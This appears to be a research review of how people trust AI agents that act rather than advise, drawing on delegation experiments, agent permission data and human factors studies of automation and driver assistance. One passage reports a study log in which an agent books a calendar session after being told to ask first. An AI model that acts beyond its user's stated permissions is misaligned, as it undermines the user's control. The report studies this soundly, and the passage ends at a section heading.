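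Users may also be slower to abandon an agent than Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest. Among participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, but they were making a fresh choice. An undecided user whose agent is already running will find it easiest to do nothing, which leaves the agent in charge.

Algorithm appreciation rests on a belief, held without seeing a track record, that algorithms are good at a certain kind of task. It doesn't require a first estimate. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 39 of 52 people chose to see advice from an algorithm rather than from another participant. But the belief is about finding the right answer, and an agent must also type the right date and stop where its user would want it to. Appreciation should therefore carry over to agents when the task is mostly choosing well, and weaken when carrying out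 the choice has risks of its own.

People who trust an AI agent could still decline to delegate to it because they are reluctant to hand over decisions to anyone. To account for this, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ask the same participants how willing they are to delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Someone who refuses both probably wants to keep authority, as did the people in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) who preferred an AI adviser because it left them in control.

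Self-confidence should still matter, because people can compare themselves with a machine without seeing its answer. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, some participants could earn the bonus with a much less accurate forecast. They were more confident in their own forecasts than other participants were (3.20 against 2.67) and about equally confident in the model, and they chose the model less often. This implies that people will keep the tasks they find easy, yet many people want an agent to do their easy chores. The experiment could not show whether people delegate to save work, because all participants had to make their own ten forecasts even if they had bet on the model. Confidence may matter much less when delegating saves an hour.

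Experts discount advice more than other people do, and Yaniv found that more knowledgeable participants did too. One likely reason is that they have a good first estimate, but this doesn't apply if they never make one. Another likely reason, that they expect to do the job better themselves, still applies with an agent. But an agent, unlike an adviser, also lets experts put their knowledge into the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An expert's prompt typically set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's.

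On that evidence, experts may delegate more in each instruction, even if they delegate fewer tasks. But this is weak evidence about trust, because a language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may let an agent work for longer regardless of how much the user trusts it.

### Other ways to measure trust in an agent

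In a laboratory, researchers can turn a yes-or-no choice into a graded measure by attaching a price to it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf vary how much people earn for ceding control to an algorithm in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*. A manager who hands over her orders to an agent only for an extra €3 a day is more averse to it than one who does so for nothing, and researchers can make this comparison without a first estimate or a recommendation.

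For agents in everyday use, the most obvious measure is the scope of permission, or what the agent may do without asking. Researchers can grade it by the kind of action, the amount of money or the folders involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that their permission decisions depended on the scope, the risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. A narrow permission may therefore reflect a task that is hard to undo, and the same person may give the same agent more freedom elsewhere.

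Permissions also reflect the company's defaults. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several paid plans began running in August 2026 in a mode where an automated check replaces most requests for approval. Someone who compared settings from July and September would see an apparent jump in trust among people who had changed nothing. Users can also grant more than they intend. About half of those who used the program from the command line had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit almost anything in practice.

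Researchers can ask people about their attitudes directly. Pochampally and colleagues had students rate, after each task, how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting and how much they wanted to check the result. They wrote these questions because they knew of no existing instrument that covered single actions. The scales are a starting point, since they had one question per attitude and were used with 20 students. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 American adults, suggests that no single scale would fully capture what people want, because participants often wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept the final say.

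The rate of intervention, or how often users reject, stop or correct the agent, has the advantage of measuring what users do. But it depends on which decisions are counted. Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the plans it presented for approval. They would seem almost completely trusting if judged by the first figure and rather wary if judged by the second.

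The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After some 750 sessions the share was over 40%, yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to Blockchain News. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing approval, but someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. People may therefore interrupt more even as their trust grows, so researchers should compare intervention rates only between people with the same permissions.

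The measure most similar to weight of advice is the user's share of the decisions. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. Unlike the other measures, this one captures the influence of instructions users give before the agent acts. But a simple count gives the choice of a programming language the same weight as the choice of a file to edit. A large share for the agent might also mean that the user didn't care about those details.

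How much a person checks an agent's work comes closer to measuring vulnerability, because a person who doesn't check is exposed to whatever the agent did. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that work in teams, defining trust as a reduction in costly verification. The more capable models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60–85% less than the same models did without memory of that record. This comparison separates trust from a general tendency to check little. Researchers could do something similar with people by comparing those who have seen an agent's record with those who haven't, and charging both groups the same for each check. Without such a comparison, the measure is hard to interpret because checking can also vary with time and fatigue, as it did among the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*.

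None of these measures shows whether the trust was justified. To judge that, researchers need to know when the agent was wrong, as they do with decision aids. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one, then testing the reviewers with harmless but materially incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. The share of these planted errors that a reviewer approves is a direct measure of overreliance, but it works only if the agent asks for approval before acting. If the agent never asks, a researcher would have to plant the error in finished work and see whether anyone finds it.

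## Do people trust the same AI differently when it acts instead of advising?

People usually report less trust in an AI when it acts than when it advises. But in most studies, the AI that acts also differs from the one that advises in other ways. In one of the two experiments that best control for these differences, the gap in trust depended on what the AI told its user. In the other, there was no gap.

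### One agent, five tasks

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them knew ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar tool. In a 45-minute session, each student did the same five tasks in the same order. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students gave the ratings below on a scale from 1 to 5.

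| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted OpenClaw least on the email task, where their wish to approve its actions was also by far the strongest. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students mentioned this in their written comments, and 18 wanted a preview. They did not want to check the result significantly more than on other tasks, perhaps because checking an email is little use once it has been sent.

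The agent did something that reached another person only in the email task. The internship task ended in a recommendation, so the study's closest comparison of action with advice is between the scores for these two tasks, 3.10 for the email and 3.95 for the internship, from the same students using the same agent. But the gap may not be due to action alone, because an email also can't be recalled, is read by a professor, and reflects on the student.

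Pochampally and colleagues think that trust dropped because the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone don't explain the drop. They point to the submission check, which still scored 3.80 for trust even though they had designed it as the task with the highest stakes. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the agent only named a file, which the student could open before handing anything in. The result suggests that high stakes don't reduce trust in advice, but stakes could still matter when an agent acts. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes.

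Students also rated the email task least successful, so some of the lost trust may be disappointment with the email. Disappointment explains less well why they wanted to approve the email, because planning had the second-lowest success rating and they had little wish to approve it.

The fixed order is another weakness, because the email came second, when students had seen the agent do only one easy search. But it also lets us see that trust was back at 3.95 on the next task, so students seem to have distrusted the agent with email without distrusting it in general.

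### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an action that the user would not have authorised, even when the output was good. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows a bad result and from "automation surprise", the confusion pilots feel when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected. A user with delegation regret understands what the agent did and accepts that the result was good, but objects that it did not ask first. One student thought it risky to let OpenClaw send the email unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

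The evidence that students felt regret is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. A student can call a missing preview risky without regretting that the email was sent.

Whether the email was unauthorised is also debatable, since the task was to write and send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still wanted a safeguard to stop OpenClaw from sending it until a person had read the text. Authorisation here seems to require both asking for an email to be sent and approving the particular email, and the students had done only the first.

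*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work without being prompted, and it separates permission from quality more clearly. In the study, 30 students and professionals read logs of an agent's week with a user. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding review sessions to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports it afterward. The slot is free and nothing goes wrong.

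Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped following the user's wishes about when to ask, and rose by 1.27 when it started following them again. In logs where the agent complied, stopped, and then complied again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though readers rated the agent's last action as appropriate (4.71).

The agent's work was correct throughout, so poor output can't explain the drop in trust. But the readers were judging how it handled someone else's calendar, and it had broken an explicit instruction to ask before booking. Booking with permission would have broken no rule, so the experiment is evidence about overstepping permission and doesn't show that people distrust agents for acting. The broken instruction might also explain why trust recovered only partly here but at once in the OpenClaw study, where nobody had told the agent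 to ask first.

### A shopping assistant that recommends or acts

*When Interfaces "Act for You"* (Balaskas et al., 2026) compared advice and action on the same tasks. Seventy-two people used a mock online shop with a chat assistant. Each person did three short tasks, such as choosing a product and a shipping option, and stopped at a review page before payment. In one mode, the assistant made recommendations and the participant did the clicking. In the other, it put the product in the cart and chose the shipping itself, and the participant could undo or change anything. Everyone used both modes, and the researchers rotated the tasks between modes.

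They also varied what the assistant told people. About half the participants saw only brief statements of what it recommended or did. The others also saw a preview of the action and a short reason for it.

When the assistant gave only brief statements, people trusted the acting version 0.35 points less than the recommending one on a five-point scale. They also felt 0.61 points less in control and 0.75 points more uneasy. When the assistant gave a preview and a reason, the effect of acting on trust shifted by 0.96 points, so people trusted the acting version more, by about 0.6 points (0.96 − 0.35). They felt about equally in control in both modes, but were still more uneasy when the assistant acted.

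Only the group that saw brief statements showed less trust when the assistant acted. Averaged over both groups, trust was slightly higher when it acted. Balaskas and colleagues nevertheless summarise this as a loss of trust when the assistant acts.

The preview raised trust even though it only showed people what was about to happen and did not ask for their consent. The remaining unease may come from the wording of the questions. The trust questions were mostly about whether the assistant's choices were reliable, while the unease questions were partly about whether people worried that it might do something unwanted. Someone can reasonably believe that an assistant chooses well and still worry about what it will do next.

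Everything the assistant did was private, cheap and easy to undo. A trust gap can therefore appear without the email task's special features, though the gap here was less than half as large.

People finished about 26 seconds sooner when the assistant acted, on tasks that otherwise took about three minutes. The odds that they would override one of its choices also tripled, but this is weak evidence of distrust, because shoppers can ignore a recommendation they dislike but have to remove an unwanted product that is already in the cart. People who saw the preview overrode the assistant about as often as those who didn't.

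The exact figures need confirmation because the paper gives an average of 5.18 for how transparent one group found the assistant, on a scale that ends at 5.

An earlier study of a tutoring robot, *Does It Affect You?* (2022), also suggests that people trust an AI less when it acts partly because its actions are unexplained. Students trusted the robot less when it intervened than when it stayed silent, notified them of something or made a suggestion. They lost more trust when it timed its interventions by signs of negative emotion, possibly because that timing was harder to understand.

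### Whom people would allow to act for them

People might be more willing to let an AI act if it shared their values. Park and colleagues tested this by building three chatbots for each participant, based on the participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. The first bot recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision.

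Participants read all three bots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. When they chose which bot they would want to ask, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but opposed their decision (40% of cases).

That preference faded when the bots were given tasks. For each of six new tasks, participants chose which bot, if any, to consult and which, if any, to let act on their behalf. For each of five messages from friends who wanted advice, they chose whether to write the reply themselves or let a bot draft one they could edit. They turned down all three bots in 27% of the drafting choices, compared with 12% for consulting and 38% for acting. When they did let a bot act, they chose the three about equally often, so sharing a participant's values did not make a bot more likely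 to be chosen.

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative, because the same people answered about the same six tasks. The gap was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 20 to 32). Possible harm to other people doesn't seem to explain the gap, since participants refused to let a bot act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for tasks that affected others, such as screening job candidates (40%).

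But the acting bots also took over the decision. A participant who consulted a bot about giving $1,000 to charity would still choose the amounts, while the acting bot would "decide how to split your $1,000 across causes". Even a bot that only wrote and sent an apology would choose words that the participant hadn't seen. The 26 points therefore combine reluctance to give up the decision with reluctance to give up the action. Some participants also refused drafts, which suggests that some people want to do the work themselves even when they keep the final say, but the drafting tasks involved different situations.

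Participants made these hypothetical choices without seeing what a bot would have done for them. They also answered the questions about consulting and acting on the same screen, one above the other, which made the difference between the roles easy to notice. With a real inbox, they might have been more cautious, or they might have accepted more help because it saved them work.

### Stated preferences and actual use

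The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports early findings from a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions. About eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking makes it slower. Among respondents who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake.

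These answers are only stated attitudes. The respondents weren't comparing an agent and an adviser they had used, and choosing the slower system had no downside for them. The answers match the students' wish to approve their emails, but they give little idea of how many interruptions people would accept in an ordinary week.

*Choose Your Agent* recorded both what people said they preferred and what they did. Its 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips to earn real bonuses. The same language model played one of three roles in each game. As an adviser, it recommended an offer that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the player's own offer. As a delegate, it made the offer itself, and the player couldn't veto it. On every turn, players could use the AI or play without it.

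Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for future games and 19% the delegate. But players had used the two at much closer rates, for 55% of their offers in adviser games and 49% in delegate games.

They also changed 29% of the adviser's offers before submitting them, so the AI's own offer went out unchanged about 39% of the time in adviser games (0.55 × 0.71), less often than in delegate games. By that measure, people relied more on the delegate, even though far fewer of them preferred that role.

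This doesn't show that they trusted the delegate more. Each game offered the AI in only one role, so players chose between using it and playing on their own, never directly between an adviser and a delegate. They also had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, which left less time to review the adviser's suggestions. The delegate needed no review, so some players may have let it act because that was easier.

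### What a clean comparison would look like

A clean test would use the same model, task and content and change only who carries out the action. For the email to the professor, researchers could randomly assign students to one of three versions of the test.

| Version | What the student sees | Who sends the email |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The finished email | The student |
| Approval | The finished email | The agent, once the student agrees |
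| Notification | The same email, just after it was sent | The agent, without asking |

In both the advice and approval versions, the student reads the email and decides, so the difference in trust between them would show the effect of letting the agent carry out the action. The difference in trust between approval and notification would show the effect of taking away the student's chance to decide before the agent acts.

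The email would have to be written in advance, with the same mistakes in every version. Students in the first two groups should be able to accept or reject it but not edit it, or they would be rating a better email than the third group. The researchers would also need ratings from students who rejected the email, because otherwise the first two groups would include only students who liked it enough to accept it.

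People may trust the agent less because it can fail in more ways, which would be sensible. A single question about trust would therefore not be enough. Asking separately about its judgement, execution and restraint would show which of these they doubt.

As a further step, Pochampally and colleagues call for independently varying whether the action can be undone and whether other people see it, while keeping the stakes the same. In the email example, half the students could have an hour to recall the message, and half the messages could go to a private folder instead of the professor.

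Such a test would need far more than 20 people. Suppose acting lowers trust by 0.35 points, as in the shopping experiment with brief statements, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, as they did for the email task. The test would then need just over 100 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* reports the closest experiment so far. Its 450 participants supplied real personal information, including facts they wanted to keep private, and an agent then spoke for them in a group chat about a work meeting or a family trip. The other members of the chat were simulated. The same model wrote the messages at all three levels of autonomy described earlier.

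Trust, privacy concerns and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between people whose agent sent every message itself and people who approved every message. Trust was 0.49 points higher when the agent asked only about sensitive messages. This difference was largest when the agent could access everything the participant had supplied, including the private facts.

People may have trusted the two agents differently even though the experiment found no significant difference. It also varied how much personal information the agent could use, which left 50 people in each of nine conditions, so it could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in the shopping experiment. The messages also varied, because the model wrote new ones for each participant and those who approved messages could edit them.

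The gap may also be absent because each participant used only one version of the agent, whereas in the OpenClaw, shopping and adviser-choice studies the same people judged an AI in both roles. People may mind an agent acting mainly when they have just seen it ask or advise. If so, those studies overstate how much acting lowers trust among people who have only seen the agent act.

Even this experiment had no purely advisory version. The agent that needed approval still sent the messages once the participant agreed, so the comparison is between the last two rows of the table. The effect of having users send the messages themselves remains untested.

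## How do people perform when automation carries out actions instead of informing them?

Trust ratings don't measure whether people would notice an agent's mistake or could take over if it stopped. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested both for decades, mostly by putting pilots, plant operators and students in simulators and making the automation fail. Their experiments mostly show that people do better with more automation while it works, but the results differ on how much worse people do when it fails.

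### Why people lose track of an automated task

A pilot flying by hand knows her altitude because she keeps correcting it, but when the autopilot takes over, she knows it only if she checks. Researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in a task and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has lost it because a machine took over the work is "out of the loop".

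Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying stored rules. How much situation awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed. They thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, since people think less about a decision they receive than one they have to make. If they are right, telling people to watch more carefully would help only a little, because watching is passive.

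Inattention is a separate problem. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its failures warrant, and it appears mostly when people have other work to do at the same time. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It causes people to miss problems the machine didn't report (errors of omission) and to follow wrong recommendations (errors of commission). In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

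An agent that acts without asking gives its user no recommendation to follow, so only errors of omission remain. For example, the traveller can fail to notice that the agent booked her flight for the wrong Thursday.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what is left for people to do in an automated factory or cockpit. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider the operator unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over if it fails.

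Taking over from automation is hard for people who rarely do the work themselves. Manual skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at running the process by hand. They will have to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine operation. They also lack an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators who have to take over quickly have no time for that.

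Monitoring automation is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

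Bainbridge's argument about supervising decisions is the most relevant to AI. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check in real time whether those decisions are correct. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and the company bought the computer because it thought his judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, which is too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. It may take an hour to find the best flight to Oslo and ten seconds to see that the ticket is for the wrong day, although checking whether a better flight was available takes longer.

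Another of her ironies is that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Displays that inform and displays that instruct

Researchers give people different kinds of help with the same task to test whether it matters which part the machine does. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which the aircraft picked up ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

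Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. One plausible reason is that a pilot who has to work out her own response from a status display has another chance to notice that its description doesn't fit the way the aircraft is handling.

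Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with a simulated military task in which people matched weapons to targets under time pressure. They compared automation that only organised the information with three kinds that recommended a decision. The automation was right either 60% or 80% of the time. At 80%, a wrong output reduced accuracy more when it was a recommendation. At 60%, wrong outputs from both kinds of automation hurt performance. People may have relied more on recommendations that were usually good, much as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were most easily misled by the assistant that had always been right.

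None of these systems carried out an action, so the experiments compare two kinds of advice.

Experiments in which the machine also carries out the action are rarer. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested 12 professional pilots in a simulated attack mission. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer made that decision too. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation, even though full automation left them less to do. Hancock bases his argument for keeping a human in charge of weapons on the pilots' measured performance, whereas such arguments are usually moral or legal.

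Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, varied whether the person or the computer monitored the task, generated options, chose one and carried it out. While the automation worked, having the computer carry out the actions helped people most. After it failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Of these results, this one comes closest to comparing advice with action. It suggests that carrying out the actions keeps people ready to take over, even if a computer chooses them, though the evidence comes from a single laboratory task.

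### What 18 experiments add up to

Human factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, using a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with another colleague. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage.

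The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the systems from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. It then ranked them by people's results, treating two systems as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for exact reversal. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. Of the three possible pairs of systems, two agree with the ranking by automation, none disagrees and one is tied on performance. A common version of tau that allows for ties divides the agreeing pairs, minus the disagreeing ones, by the square root of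 the number of untied pairs in one ranking times the number in the other:

tau = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The pooled figures show how consistently results rose or fell with automation, not by how much. They would be the same whether the best system saved people a second or an hour.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
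| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is strong only for performance while the automation worked. The published analysis used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed p-values, recalculated from the published test statistics, are about 0.001 for performance while the automation worked, 0.06 for performance after a breakdown, 0.10 for awareness and 0.23 for workload. Results also varied widely between experiments. Workload fell with more automation in six, rose in two and did not change in four.

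The analysts then looked for what distinguished strong trade-offs from weak ones. They picked out six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action. The average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine chooses for them. Their explanation resembles Endsley and Kiris's and draws on the finding that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

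The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments contributed a figure for performance after a breakdown (−0.82 and −1), and two of the meta-analysts had worked on both. The analysts also drew the line after seeing the data. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots and the military-task experiment support the idea better because they compared the two sides of the line directly, although they tested wrong advice and not a breakdown.

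The line also falls earlier than the one between advice and action. For the traveller, it lies between a program that ranks the eleven flights and one that recommends the 9:40, so a chatbot that tells her which ticket to buy is already past it. If the claim is right, some of the harm that people might blame on acting agents begins when an AI starts making recommendations. The claim doesn't cover whether buying the ticket for her makes things worse.

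### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they deny that anyone has shown it in complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those used military personnel working outside their expertise. When the four are combined, nearly every tau is zero. The two exceptions, one negative (−0.82) and one positive (1), both concern performance while the automation worked.

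Some of those zeros may reflect real effects that the experiments were too small to detect, since the meta-analysis scored every non-significant difference as a tie. The table also leaves out the best evidence for a trade-off among professionals, which comes from Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, the exception with a tau of 1. The meta-analysis recorded the benefit of more automation in that experiment but not the harm from wrong commands, apparently because it counted only complete breakdowns as failures.

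Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degrees of automation are a useful idea for designers. Several airlines defined fixed levels of automation but later dropped them, because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would answer some of the complaints about its usefulness. Jamieson and Skraaning see little point in refining a model that they think predicts badly.

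*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction that operators' situation awareness falls as automation increases. Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, where they ran test procedures on the pressure relief system either manually or with a computer program at one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation. Neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed measurably.

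The most serious objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the program supporting the crew kept working in the test scenarios, where the fault was a plant valve that failed to close. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself stops or gives wrong instructions. A fault-management program that keeps working might well improve how people manage faults.

That is a fair objection to the experiment as a test of the theory, but the result still matters because equipment often fails while the automation is working as designed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, bad data from a sensor triggered an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Operators need to cope with such failures too, and the nuclear experiment suggests that more automation doesn't always make that harder.

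The finding on awareness is weaker. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, which Wickens and colleagues say is partly a test of general knowledge about the plant. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also point out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference in how crews handled failures, and that it didn't measure performance when nothing went wrong. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance hadn't changed. The crews' opinion still deserves some weight, because experienced operators may sense a risk that a handful of scenarios would not expose.

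Wickens and colleagues call the effect's relevance to real workplaces an open issue, and this evidence supports that view. It is well supported in laboratory tasks that people perform better with automation when it works. Their performance likely suffers when it fails, but how much is unknown and probably depends on how the automation is designed as well as on how much it does. A presentation published by NASA includes a proposal to make automation more transparent, so that people understand what it is doing, and raises the question of whether this could reduce the harm from failures without losing the benefits.

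### How users of language-model agents differ from operators

The nuclear crews held licences and the pilots had trained for emergencies, but people who use an AI agent have seldom been trained to supervise it. They often know the task well, so losing skill is a smaller worry for simple errands. Someone who has let an agent book her flights for a year can still book one herself. The problem is worse for a programmer whose agent has written 5,000 lines of code, because she may never have known how those lines work. She can still program, but she doesn't know the current state of the code. Bainbridge's operators came in early to learn the current state of their process, and she may need much longer than half an hour to do the same.

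Operators are also paid to watch automation, whereas an agent's user typically hands over a task in order to do something else. The limits of human vigilance hardly matter if the user isn't watching at all. Research on complacency applies more directly, since it finds that people neglect automation when other work competes for their attention.

The user of an AI agent usually has more time to respond than a pilot does, however. Many of the experiments measure how fast people respond, because an aircraft can't stop in the air while the pilot thinks. Bainbridge saw little difficulty with processes that are simple and cheap to shut down, and many agent tasks are like this. If an agent stops halfway through comparing hotels, the user can read what it has done and carry on an hour later. Slow recovery matters more when the agent has already sent something or spent money.

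In a simulator, operators know the task and what counts as a failure. An agent's user may ask for a spreadsheet in the morning and a complaint letter in the afternoon, and she learns little about its reliability on one from its work on the other. She has an advantage over the operator, because the goal is hers and she can recognise a result she didn't want. Many experiments also include several failures in one session, and people tend to get better at detecting failures after the first, but only if they find out that something went wrong.

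The meta-analysis's evidence on failure comes from breakdowns, which are probably the least dangerous way for an agent to fail, because the user can see that the work isn't done. An agent that misreads a date and keeps going is more like the faulty command display. But the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study could still have ignored a wrong command, whereas an agent's user may learn of the mistake only after it has taken effect.

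## Do drivers trust systems that steer and brake less than systems that warn?

Car drivers resemble users of AI agents more than pilots or plant operators do, because most have never been trained to supervise automation. Many cars also have two versions of the same safety system, one that warns and one that acts. Lane departure warning beeps, flashes or vibrates when the car starts to leave its lane and the driver hasn't signalled. Lane departure prevention steers slightly, or brakes lightly on one side, to bring the car back. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to hit the one in front, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes.

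Systems that warn and systems that steer or brake detect the same danger, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons of advice with action. The results are still mixed. Drivers who tried several systems gave a steering system lower trust ratings than a warning system, but most drivers whose cars can do both leave automatic steering switched on.

### Trust ratings after 33,584 miles

In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-supported US research organisation, lent new cars to 54 of its employees, some for a single trip and others for several weeks. They drove 33,584 miles in four models, then rated their agreement with five statements about each system, such as that it was dependable. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from −2 to +2, with higher scores meaning more trust.

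| System | What it does | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Side-view assist | Warns of a car in the next lane, or shows it on a screen | 0.98 |
| Forward collision warning | Warns of a car ahead | 0.71 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls speed and the distance to the car ahead | 0.67 |
| Lane departure warning | Warns when the car leaves its lane | 0.53 |
| Active lane keeping | Steers to help keep the car in its lane | 0.20 |

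Active lane keeping scored 0.33 points below lane departure warning, a gap just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). This is the table's only direct comparison between a system that acts and one that warns, because the employees did not rate automatic braking separately.

The other scores don't consistently depend on whether a system acts. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates the whole time it is on, yet people trusted it about as much as a collision warning. Trust in adaptive cruise control also varied greatly by car, from 0.30 in the Honda, where drivers said it changed speed late and harshly, to 0.93 in the Infiniti. That difference is almost twice the gap in trust between warning and steering.

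Some of the low score for active lane keeping may also be due to the two cars that had it. All four models had lane departure warning, but only the Audi and the Honda had active lane keeping, and the analysis did not adjust for the car when it compared systems. Drivers complained that active lane keeping lost track of lane markings and made corrections that felt wrong or uncomfortable, and they complained even more often about its controls and displays.

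One of the five statements was that the system's actions would have a harmful or injurious outcome. Drivers can more easily agree with that about a system that turns the wheel than about one that beeps, even if both detect lane markings equally well. A lower score for the steering system could therefore reflect a reasonable view that a steering error is more dangerous than a false beep. The employees also worked for a road safety organisation and had agreed to keep the systems on, so they may have been more patient with them than other drivers.

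### What drivers leave switched on

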